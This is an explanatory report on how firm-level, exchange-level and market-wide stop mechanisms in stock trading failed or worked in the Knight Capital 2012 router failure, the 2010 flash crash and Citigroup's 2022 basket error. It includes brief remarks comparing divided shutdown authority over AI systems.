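# Layered stop mechanisms after the Knight Capital failure: firm, exchange and market-wide halts, and the parallel for AI systems

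## Who can stop trading, and what each of them can stop

In stock markets, a stop mechanism is any control that refuses an order, cuts off a trading firm, or suspends trading in one stock or in all stocks. US markets have such controls inside the firms that send orders, at the exchanges that receive them, and across the whole market. On 1 August 2012, no control at any of these levels stopped a faulty order router at Knight Capital, a large US brokerage, before it had sent out unwanted orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm about $460 million.

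Controls existed at each level that morning, but different bodies ran them, and they acted on different quantities, such as the size of an order, the price of a stock or the level of an index. A fault could therefore build up a huge position without triggering any of them. Authority over an AI system is similarly divided, as its developer, the company whose data centres run it and a government may each have some power to shut it off.

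### From customer to clearing house

FINRA's *How Online Stock Trading Works* gives the example of a customer who uses a phone app to buy 25 shares at $10 each. (FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the US brokerage industry's own supervisory body.) The order goes first to the customer's broker-dealer, a firm registered to trade securities for customers or for itself, with direct access to exchanges. The firm checks the order against the law and its own policies, then either fills it or chooses where to send it. It may choose a trading venue, which can be an exchange or an alternative trading system, a system that matches buyers with sellers but is not an exchange. Or it may pass the order to a wholesale broker-dealer, which can sell the customer shares it already holds or route the order onward. Knight was a wholesale broker-dealer.

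Software called a router usually splits a large customer order, the parent order, into smaller child orders and sends them to different venues. Larry Tabb, founder of the research firm TABB Group, said at the hearing printed as the Senate Banking Committee's *Computerized Trading* (2012) that an order for 50,000 shares can easily turn into 200 trades. US stocks then traded on 13 exchanges and some 50 alternative systems. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled 79.1 per cent of trading in its own listed shares in 2005 but only 25.1 per cent in 2009, according to *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010) by Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. An exchange that halts a stock on its own therefore leaves dozens of other places to trade it.

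Every order carries the market participant identifier that gives the broker-dealer electronic access to the venue. The SEC (2010) explained that the broker-dealer is legally responsible for all trading under that identifier, even when a customer uses it to send orders directly. By 2010, some exchanges were responding to orders in under a millisecond, too fast for a person to review each one.

After a venue matches a buyer with a seller, a clearing house stands between them until they pay and deliver, which now takes one business day. For virtually all US stock trades between brokers, this is the National Securities Clearing Corporation, a DTCC subsidiary described in DTCC's *Clearing & Settlement Services*. The clearing house guarantees to complete the trade if one side fails. The Industry Working Group's *SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012) is a letter that exchanges, FINRA and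 the clearing house sent to the SEC eight weeks after Knight's failure. It reports that the guarantee then began only at midnight on the day after the trade, and that some firms held back their trade reports until late in the day so they could net purchases against sales. Late reporting limited the clearing house's ability to track what a firm owed while the market was open.

If a firm refuses an order before it reaches a venue, there is no trade to unwind. Any later stop leaves completed trades in place, and they proceed to settlement.

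### Four stops and one remedy

The broker-dealer can refuse an order before it leaves the firm. The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires automatic checks that do this, called pre-trade controls. They must block orders that appear erroneous, for instance because of their size or price, and orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold the firm has set in advance. With limited exceptions, the firm must keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, which makes it responsible for them. If it sets a threshold badly, or fails to apply it to one of its accounts, the threshold will not stop the orders it should. Checks on single orders can also miss a faulty router that sends thousands of small orders at ordinary prices, because each order looks correct and only a running total would reveal the problem.

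If bad orders do get out, the firm can shut down its own system, or an exchange can use a kill switch, a control that cancels a firm's open orders, prevents new ones, or both. The natural trigger is exposure, meaning how much the firm has at stake across all its stocks. The Industry Working Group proposed a measure called peak net notional exposure. In its example, a firm buys 100 shares of one company at $10 and sells 40 of them, which leaves it $600 long. It also sells short 100 shares of another company at $5 (selling shares it does not own) and buys back 20, which leaves it $400 short. The two positions add up to an exposure of $1,000. Offsetting them would give $200 and hide most of the risk.

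Under the proposal, each exchange would track this figure through the day, warn the firm as it neared its limit, and shut down the firm's trading session if it went over. Chris Concannon of the trading firm Virtu Financial told the senators in September 2012 that futures exchanges had used kill switches for years, while the stock market was still exploring them. He called them a secondary defence behind a firm's own limits, and said one would have severely reduced the damage on 1 August. The Working Group also thought its design would have helped, based on preliminary data.

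The exchange that lists a stock can pause trading in it. The current system, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), bars trades outside a moving price band. For most large companies, the edge of the band lies 5 per cent from the average price of the previous five minutes, according to FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, which every other venue has to observe.

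LULD operates only between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m., and trading hours are getting longer. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, which has the same owner as the NYSE, set 6 December 2026 as the start of 23-hour trading (Ehsan, 2026, *Nasdaq and NYSE Arca Are Set to Launch 23-Hour Stock Trading*). The NYSE plans its own session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., with separate price limits of 20 per cent (EconoTimes, 2026, *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits*). Who can pause a stock, and after how large a move, will therefore depend partly on the time of day.

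A market-wide circuit breaker halts all US stock trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent at any time ends the day's session. The halt is automatic, because the exchanges and FINRA have all written the same triggers into their rules. The exchanges first adopted the breakers in 1988, and by mid-2012 only one halt had occurred, in 1997, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (2012). Four more followed in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th (TD Ameritrade, 2020).

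An exchange can cancel trades after they happen, but this does not stop trading in progress. Exchange rules allow cancellation of a clearly erroneous trade, meaning one made too far from a reference price, regardless of the size of the loss. A firm that mistakenly buys a billion dollars' worth of shares at ordinary prices therefore has to keep them or sell them.

### The flash crash of May 2010

When Knight failed, the stops that act on price were being rebuilt because of the flash crash of 6 May 2010. An already weak market began to fall faster shortly after 2:30 p.m. that day. One institution was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the commission that regulates US futures markets. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 573 points in five minutes.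 At 2:47 p.m. it stood 9.16 per cent below the previous close, and it then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. One stock that had opened above $40 traded for a penny and closed above $40 again. The market-wide breakers did not trip because their lowest trigger was a fall of 10 per cent, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall that large would not have halted trading. The NYSE slowed trading in individual stocks under its own rule, but orders moved to other venues, where prices kept falling. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, found this pattern in the shares of three large companies. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those before the plunge, and they cancelled trades in 286 securities.

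Each of these failures led to a repair. Because one exchange's slowdown had only moved the selling elsewhere, the SEC approved a pilot programme of pauses that bound every venue, triggered by a 10 per cent move in five minutes. A single mistaken trade could set off a pause, so LULD was meant to replace the pilot and prevent such trades. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendments No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2012) lowered the first market-wide trigger from 10 to 7 per cent, replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500, and kept the 7 per cent trigger active until 3:25 p.m. If the S&P 500 fell 9 per cent by 2:47 p.m. today, trading would stop. New rules on erroneous trades also reduced the exchanges' discretion over which ones to cancel.

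### Which rules came before Knight

People often describe all of these measures as responses to Knight. Most of them are older.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | Flash crash |
| 10 June 2010 | SEC approves the pilot of single-stock pauses, for S&P 500 companies |
| 10 September 2010 | SEC extends the pilot to more stocks and approves clearer standards for cancelling trades |
| 3 November 2010 | SEC adopts the market access rule |
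| 23 June 2011 | SEC extends the pilot to nearly all remaining listed stocks |
| 31 May 2012 | SEC approves LULD and the redesigned market-wide breakers |
| **1 August 2012** | **Knight Capital's failure** |
| 28 September 2012 | Industry Working Group proposes exposure limits at exchanges; exchange kill switches follow |
| 2014 | SEC adopts Regulation SCI, on the reliability of exchanges' and other venues' own systems |
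| 2018 | The European Union's MiFID II rules, which include controls on algorithmic trading, begin to apply |

The SEC proposed the market access rule in January 2010, before the flash crash. It was aimed mainly at customers who traded through a broker's identifier with no checks, but it also covered a broker-dealer's own orders. The SEC (2010) published the final rule on 15 November. It took effect 60 days later and gave firms another six months to comply, so the general deadline fell in mid-July 2011. Knight had therefore been legally required to run pre-trade controls for about a year when its router failed. The company also knew that price bands were coming, since its general counsel had sent the SEC comments on the LULD plan in June 2011, according to the approval order in the Federal Register (2012).

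LULD and the new market-wide breakers had been approved but were not yet operating on 1 August 2012, so the market was relying on the pilot pauses and the old triggers of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Eight weeks after the failure, the Industry Working Group still counted both among future mechanisms.

Knight did not prompt all of the later measures either. Work on a rule for venues' systems was already under way in August 2012, and Schapiro responded to the failure by asking her staff to speed it up. Knight's clearest influence was on exchange kill switches, because its losses exposed a gap left by two years of work on price-based stops. The Working Group wrote that order and trade volumes were abnormally high that morning but prices did not dislocate significantly, so neither the single-stock pauses nor the rules on erroneous trades prevented or reversed the damage. Its main proposal was that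 exchanges measure a firm's exposure instead.

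## How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes without being stopped

Knight accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012, and one of its routers, SMARS, accounted for 1 per cent or more. SMARS received parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent child orders to outside venues. The most detailed account of the failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

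### The old code and the missed server

On 1 August 2012 the NYSE was due to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme to attract small investors with better prices. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. It intended this code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but had never removed from its servers, where an order could still activate it.

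SMARS used a yes-or-no setting, called a flag, to activate Power Peg. Knight reused the same flag for the new program. This was safe only if technicians removed Power Peg from every server, because a flagged order would start it on any server that still had the old code.

Power Peg had also lost its ability to stop once an order was filled. When Knight was still using it, a counter tracked the shares traded for each parent order, and the code stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the SMARS code so that another application could use it, but did not retest Power Peg afterwards. From then on, Power Peg would have kept trading after filling a customer's order for 500 shares.

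Knight installed the new code a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July 2012. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers that ran SMARS. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to, although other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code.

### The morning of 1 August

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., as SMARS processed customer orders that qualified for the new program but were for trading before the market opened at 9:30. One of Knight's internal systems began sending e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these before the open. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC considered them a chance to find and fix the fault before the open, but a reader would have needed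 to know what Power Peg was, and Knight had stopped using it nine years earlier.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the new program's orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were filled but did not pass this information to SMARS.

SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into millions of child orders, resulting in 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks for more than 397 million shares. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, averaging about 100 shares each. Stephen Massocca of the brokerage Wedbush noticed the pattern during the first hour. He told Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak, in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*, that stocks were trading millions of shares "100 shares at a time".

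Knight ended up about $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks and about $3.15 billion short in the other 74. Under peak net notional exposure, the measure that the exchanges later proposed, these positions add up to $6.65 billion. Offsetting them would give only $350 million.

People inside and outside the firm saw the problem early. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced) compared NYSE trading volume that morning with the average of the previous seven days. Volume across all stocks was 12 per cent above average in the first minute and 116 per cent above it by the third. The gap peaked at 9:58, when volume was six times greater than usual. Duncan Niederauer, the NYSE's chief executive, said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the open.

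Knight's staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the source, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Their suspicion of it was understandable, since the trouble had begun on the first day of the new program. But the new code was all that kept flagged orders from starting Power Peg on those servers, so removing it spread the fault from one server to the others.

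Accounts differ on how the episode ended. The SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending the orders. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that NYSE floor officials first called Knight at about 9:35 and had to call several times before they decided to shut the firm off. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the events, whereas the SEC had investigated. Both accounts could be true, because an exchange can disconnect a firm only from the exchange's own systems, so the firm can still trade elsewhere.

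### Why Knight's own controls failed

Knight checked for erroneous orders in the three systems that received customers' orders, managed them and filled some of them internally. All of these checks came before SMARS, its order router. The 212 orders were genuine, and the error arose only after the last check. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate pre-trade controls at the point where orders left SMARS, and suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. With 212 orders going in and millions coming out, this comparison would have exposed the fault very quickly.

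One control limited the prices SMARS could use. It capped the limit price of a buy order at 9.5 per cent above the best offer in the market when SMARS received the parent order, and it set a matching floor for sell orders. If the best offer was $20, SMARS could bid up to $21.90. The control would let through any number of unwanted orders as long as the price moved by less than 9.5 per cent. It also did not apply to orders that Knight received before the open for a stock's opening auction, and the SEC placed the 212 orders that caused the loss in this group.

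The unwanted shares collected in a holding account called the 33 Account, which received, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. Power Peg was producing such trades. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position but had not linked the account to any control that could block orders. Knight's total position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered almost at once, even if the first minutes were slower than average.

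Other limits had the same weakness. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that had been sent but not yet filled. No firm-wide threshold could block new orders. Knight had the means to build an automatic stop, since certain strategies in one trading group shut down when they exceeded limits based on their profits and losses, but it had not built one for its router.

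Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions after trades had taken place. Senior staff looking at PMON at the open saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account. PMON raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them to realise that an account had gone over. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning. Because the 33 Account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the buildup was coming from.

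Someone could still have disconnected SMARS without knowing the cause. Knight had no procedure telling staff when to do this, and relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while the system kept trading. The delay puzzled other traders. David Lauer, who had recently left a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him.

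Knight reviewed its controls before the market access rule's compliance deadline and concluded that they met the rule's requirements. The SEC found that this review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The review did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or the fact that PMON could not block an order. The firm's written description of its controls was still incomplete in the summer of 2012. In March 2012, the chief executive signed an annual certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error.

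Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in an accident in October 2011. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems, one of its market-making desks was still generating price quotes from the test data on Monday. The firm changed the system involved and added a line to a checklist, but it did not consider whether a different system could send bad orders for a different reason.

In the SEC's view, Knight could have prevented the August failure by having a second person check the installation, or by including the e-mails in its monitoring. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. The criticism is fair and these steps would have taken little effort, but they are easiest to identify in hindsight because each addresses this particular fault. Knight had already chosen a limit for the 33 Account, and making it a hard limit would have worked whatever the cause.

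### Why the stops outside the firm did little

Outside Knight, the automatic stops in force that day depended on price. Under a pilot programme, trading in a stock paused for five minutes if its price moved by a set percentage within five minutes. The trigger was 10 per cent for companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large companies, and for selected exchange-traded products. For all other stocks it was 30 per cent, or 50 per cent if the share price was below $1, as FINRA's *Trading Halts Due To Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2011) explained. The exchanges had asked for these wider triggers because smaller stocks trade less and swing more, according to the SEC's approval order in the Federal Register (2011). Many of the stocks that Knight's router disrupted were lesser-known, so the wider triggers probably applied to a good number of them.

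The SEC found that in 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20 per cent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent. In 37 of those 75, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight's trades made up over half the volume. The SEC measured these moves over the full 45 minutes, and a stock that drifted 12 per cent in half an hour would not have triggered a pause.

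Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak named five stocks in which trading did pause: Corelogic, China Cord Blood, Kronos Worldwide, Trinity Industries and Molycorp. Molycorp usually traded about 2.65 million shares a day, but more than 5.7 million changed hands in the first 45 minutes, at prices between $14.35 and $17.50. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported that the NYSE said its circuit breakers had operated normally.

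The most extreme case, Wizzard Software, is not among the five, although its shares rose from a previous close of $3.50 to $14.76. The rule compared a price only with prices from the previous five minutes, so a stock that gained 29 per cent every five minutes could more than quadruple in half an hour without a pause. When the pauses began in June 2010, they also did not operate for the first 15 minutes of the day, according to FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options*. If that was still the case in August 2012, they did not cover the first third of the episode.

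Even a pause that worked perfectly would have halted only one stock for five minutes, while the SMARS router kept trading all the others. The market-wide breakers required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, and the S&P 500 ended the day down only 0.3 per cent. Knight was also buying about as many stocks as it was selling, so its effects on any broad index would have partly cancelled out.

Regulators and exchanges judged these results differently. Schapiro wrote that the day's circuit breakers and rules on cancelling trades had helped limit the impact, according to a summary of her statement in *SEC* (2012), a note by the law firm CMS. The Industry Working Group stressed that these measures had not prevented the damage. They had different harms in mind. The pauses gave some protection to other investors, who might otherwise have traded at distorted prices, but did not stop Knight from building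 up its position.

No automatic stop outside the firm acted on the clearest sign of trouble, the number of completed trades. Schapiro said in *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable* that the data showed a mass of orders that led to real trades, with no rapid placing and cancelling of orders. She attributed the failure to "basic technology 101 issues". The NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, so nearly all of Knight's trades stood.

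### The rescue and the penalty

Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount. Knight's buying had pushed prices up and its selling had pushed them down, so it would lose money as prices returned to normal. The day after the failure, Knight estimated the cost at $440 million, according to *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012). The final figure was $461.1 million, about 7 per cent of the $6.65 billion position. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported that Knight also took a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position, and lost $764.3 million in the quarter as a whole.

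The loss soon threatened the firm's survival. Knight told clients that day to send their orders elsewhere, and at least two financial institutions announced that they had stopped trading with it. Its shares lost 75 per cent of their value in two days. Knight Capital Group (2012) later described a loss of confidence among customers and trading partners and a liquidity crisis that would have threatened its ability to continue operating.

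On 6 August six investors put $400 million into Knight: the trading firm Getco, the private equity firm Blackstone, the brokerages TD Ameritrade and Stifel Nicolaus, and the investment banks Jefferies and Stephens. In return they received preferred stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, at roughly $1.50 a share, compared with a closing price of $10.33 the day before the failure. The deal gave the investors most of the company. Until it was complete, the NYSE had Getco take over Knight's duties as official market maker in 524 NYSE securities and 156 on its sister exchange, NYSE MKT (WatersTechnology, *NYSE Reallocates Knight's DMM to Getco*). Knight's parent company and Getco combined on 1 July 2013 to form KCG Holdings.

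The SEC announced its settlement with Knight on 16 October 2013, its first case under the market access rule, according to its press release (SEC (2013)). Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of its losses from the failure, and received a formal censure. The SEC also found that Knight had broken short-selling rules, because many of the router's orders were short sales that the firm had marked as ordinary sales and had not arranged to borrow shares for.

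The settlement also required Knight to hire an independent consultant, whom it could not dismiss without SEC staff approval. The consultant had to review how Knight developed and installed software, controlled its routers and responded to incidents, and whether firm-wide capital thresholds automatically blocked orders before they were sent. Knight could propose alternatives to the consultant's recommendations, but if the consultant rejected them, Knight had to adopt the original recommendations. Once the changes were in place, the consultant had to certify that the controls were reasonably designed, and then report within 180 days on whether Knight was applying them.

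## Setting a firm's limits so that bad orders never leave

Knight had a $2 million limit, but it could not block an order. Besides setting a threshold, a firm has to decide what to measure and who may change the threshold, and it has to place an automatic check at the last point before orders reach a venue. It then has to test the check and review it as its business changes.

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage a broker-dealer's risks and lets the firm set the numerical limits. The European Union's equivalent is RTS 6, a set of technical standards under MiFID II for firms that trade by algorithm. The current guide to RTS 6 is the non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets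 regulator. It draws on a 2024 review in which EU supervisors found that most firms had pre-trade controls but some ran them poorly.

### What to measure

The thresholds in Rule 15c3-5 apply to running totals. A credit threshold usually covers a customer's orders, and a capital threshold covers the firm's own trading. Firms can add finer limits by industry or by individual security. The rule also requires a separate check for mistaken orders, including apparent duplicates, which can examine orders one at a time or over a short period. Checking over a short period matters most for a fault like Knight's.

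The rule also requires the firm to block orders in securities that a customer may not trade, admit only authorised people to its trading systems, and send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five controls, most of which would have done little against Knight's router.

| Control | What it limits | Likely effect on Knight's router |
|---|---|---|
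| Price collar | How far an order's price may be from a reference price | Little, since most trades took place near market prices |
| Maximum order value | The value of a single order | Little, since trades averaged about 100 shares |
| Maximum order volume | The number of shares in a single order | Little, for the same reason |
| Message limit | How many messages, such as new orders and cancellations, the firm sends to a venue | A stop, if set close to the router's normal rate |
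| Repeated execution throttle | How many times an automated strategy may repeat | Probably a stop, since the old code kept repeating the same orders |

ESMA expects a firm to apply all five to every instrument it trades by algorithm, unless it can justify, in its annual self-assessment, leaving one out. The EU's definition of algorithmic trading excludes software that only chooses a venue but includes software that slices orders. Knight's router did both, so the rules would have covered it.

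In the briefing, ESMA also says that a firm should apply limits to the parent order as well as checking the value and volume of each child order. When an algorithm sends the child orders, the firm should add them up and compare the total with the parent. The stated aim is to prevent loops in the algorithm, which is the kind of fault Knight's router had.

The SEC suggested a similar comparison for Knight's router. If each of the 212 customer orders had been for 500 shares, they would have totaled 106,000 shares. The router traded about 147,000 shares a second on average, so at that rate it would have passed that total within the first second. The customer's order sets the threshold, so the firm does not have to judge how large a position it can afford.

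A simple total of shares sent would exceed the parent order in normal trading, because a router often sends a child order to one venue, cancels it unfilled and tries another. The check therefore has to count only the shares already traded and those in orders still open. It also has to run separately from the code it checks, so that a change to that code cannot disable it, as one did with Power Peg's counter.

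### How high to set the threshold

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says a firm should use reasonable business judgement to set the dollar figure. The firm should base it on research into a customer's business, finances and trading patterns. It should be ready to explain why it chose the figure, how the figure meaningfully limits its exposure, and how it checks that the figure is still appropriate. ESMA also expects a documented method, based on quantitative data, that accounts for the type of trading, the venues, the firm's risk tolerance, and how easily and at what prices each instrument trades.

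If Knight's $6.65 billion position grew evenly, at about $2.46 million a second, dividing a limit by that rate gives the time Knight would have taken to reach it. Multiplying the limit by Knight's overall loss rate of about 6.9 per cent gives a rough estimate of the loss from stopping there.

| Limit on the total position | Time to reach it | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
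| $10 million | 4 seconds | $700,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| $2 billion | 13 minutes 32 seconds | $139 million |

The true times for the smaller limits were probably somewhat longer, because NYSE trading volume surged only after the first minute. The estimated losses for small limits are probably too high, since a small position moves prices less and is easier to sell. Even so, a limit of $1 billion, 500 times the one Knight had chosen, would have prevented about 85 per cent of the loss if it had blocked orders automatically.

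A limit that is too low blocks genuine orders. At a firm as large as Knight, a $2 million cap on all trading would have stopped ordinary business almost as soon as the market opened, and customers would have had to take their orders elsewhere. A low limit can also add risk. Suppose a firm buys one stock and plans to sell another short as a hedge, so that a general fall in the market would hurt it less. If the firm hits the limit between the two trades, it holds the first stock without the hedge.

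The $2 million limit made sense for the 33 Account, which should normally have held little. A firm can set a tight limit on a quantity that is usually close to zero. It needs a looser limit for the whole business, to catch faults that the tight limits miss.

The broker Liquidnet made the opposite mistake. The market access rule applies when it gives customers that are not broker-dealers access to its three alternative trading systems. From 2019 to 2023, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Liquidnet, Inc* (2025), it nearly always gave such customers on the two that trade stocks a credit threshold of $1 billion, whatever their finances. Its system raised an alert at 80 per cent of the threshold, so a customer could place $800 million of orders before anyone received a warning.

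Even the $1 billion limit could be exceeded, because the system did not add a customer's orders together. It would have let a customer who had already traded $900 million place another order for $125 million. Liquidnet knew about this fault by 2020 and fixed it in early 2023. Its records indicate that no customer went over the threshold, so the SEC brought the case over the design of the controls, without having to show that they had let a bad order through. Liquidnet paid $5 million, a penalty that also covered its failure to protect customers' confidential trading data, according to the SEC announcement carried by Mondo Visione (2025).

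### Where to place the check

The gap the SEC found at Knight's router shows why the last check has to come after every system that can create, split or change an order. Otherwise, a later system can introduce an error that goes unchecked.

The check also has to refuse the order outright. Some firms had asked whether they could send a bad order and cancel it at once, a method known as "chase and cancel", or scramble the order so that the venue could not process it. The SEC staff rejected both methods because a venue might fill the order before the cancellation arrived, and a scrambled order could cause trouble in the venue's systems.

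A firm that trades on several exchanges may use the checks they supply if it controls those checks itself and has properly investigated how they work, but SEC staff expect it to coordinate them. If a firm with an overall limit of $10 million sets that limit at each of four exchanges, it can reach $40 million in total. The SEC allows it to split the limit instead, for example into $2.5 million per exchange. This keeps the total within $10 million, but the check at the busiest exchange may block a good order while $7.5 million of the limit goes unused elsewhere. A single check that every order passes through avoids this problem, although a fault in that check would affect all of the firm's trading.

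A firm should consider all of its trading, including futures and swaps, when it sets its limit under US Rule 15c3-5, but only orders in securities sent to exchanges and alternative trading systems have to count against that limit. A firm could therefore build up a large position in futures without using any of it.

### Who may change or override a limit

Rule 15c3-5 keeps the checks under the broker-dealer's control because a customer whose order is refused has a reason to want a higher limit. Only the broker-dealer that provides the access may adjust the checks during the day, and it cannot delegate that power to another company in the same group. The one exception is that the firm may, by written contract, delegate specific legal checks to a customer that is itself a broker-dealer and knows the person behind the order better than the firm does. The firm remains responsible for those checks,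 and it can never delegate the financial limits.

SEC staff accept that a firm may raise a threshold that has blocked an order, if the circumstances justify the change and the firm follows its supervisory procedures and records its reasons. Some flexibility is sensible because a customer may need to trade more than usual. But employees at the firm who are under pressure might raise a limit that has just caught a real error.

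Traders and risk managers can have a similar conflict inside the firm. ESMA deals with it by separating hard blocks, which a trader cannot override even with someone else's consent, from soft blocks, which give a warning that the trader can dismiss. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones set at lower levels. Before changing a hard block's limit, the firm has to review it thoroughly and involve its risk management and compliance staff. If a trader or trading desk can release a blocked order, ESMA does not count the control as a hard block.

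ESMA recommends that traders have to do something active, such as re-entering the order, to dismiss a soft block. Several soft blocks in a row should also alert the staff who monitor trading.

Traders should not get round a hard block by splitting the order either. This can be hard to police, because splitting orders is also a normal way to trade. In May 2018 an exchange rejected an order from Citigroup's London broker-dealer to buy 3,516,027 shares, because it exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit for a single order. Staff split it in two. The first part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction, but the second part and a matching sale did not. The purchase pushed up the price, and its fall the next morning cost the firm $2.7 million, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks and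 large investment firms.

Citigroup's review concluded that its software should have been able to split the order to fit the exchange's limit. That is reasonable when the exchange limits only single orders. But a firm's own limit is usually meant to cap the whole trade, and splitting the order defeats it unless the limit also applies to the parent order.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Four years later the same Citigroup business made a much larger error. On 2 May 2022 a London trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The fullest account is the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK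 financial firms.

The screen should have made the mistake obvious, but a data feed was down and the software replaced the missing index price with −1. The field the trader used to check the basket's value therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

A single pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them, and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them. A final window showed the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

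| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader overrode the warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by the electronic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Began to trade, then suspended automatically | 242 | $163 billion |
| Not suspended before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
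| Shares actually sold | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks worked, but they applied to only one stock at a time. They stopped any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million each, more than 11 times the value of the whole intended trade. The soft blocks had much lower thresholds, including $50 million for each stock and $100 million for the basket. The basket warning might have revealed the error, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the total value.

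Citigroup was lucky that the trading algorithm sold the shares in small pieces meant to last the whole day. At 9:07 the trader noticed an unexpected and fast-growing short position, and cancelled the basket at 9:10, about 14 minutes after it began to trade. Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. The orders traded in 13 countries, including Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. ESMA describes the 2024 review behind its briefing as a follow-up to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets.

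The people who monitored Citigroup's trading did not find the error. The team responsible was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team used a system that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an e-mail about the basket at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled it.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but its London desk had no such block. London did have a hard block on orders larger than 95 per cent of average daily trading in the stock, but applied it only to orders that bypassed the trading algorithms. The FCA concluded that either control, if applied to the basket, would have cancelled every order in it.

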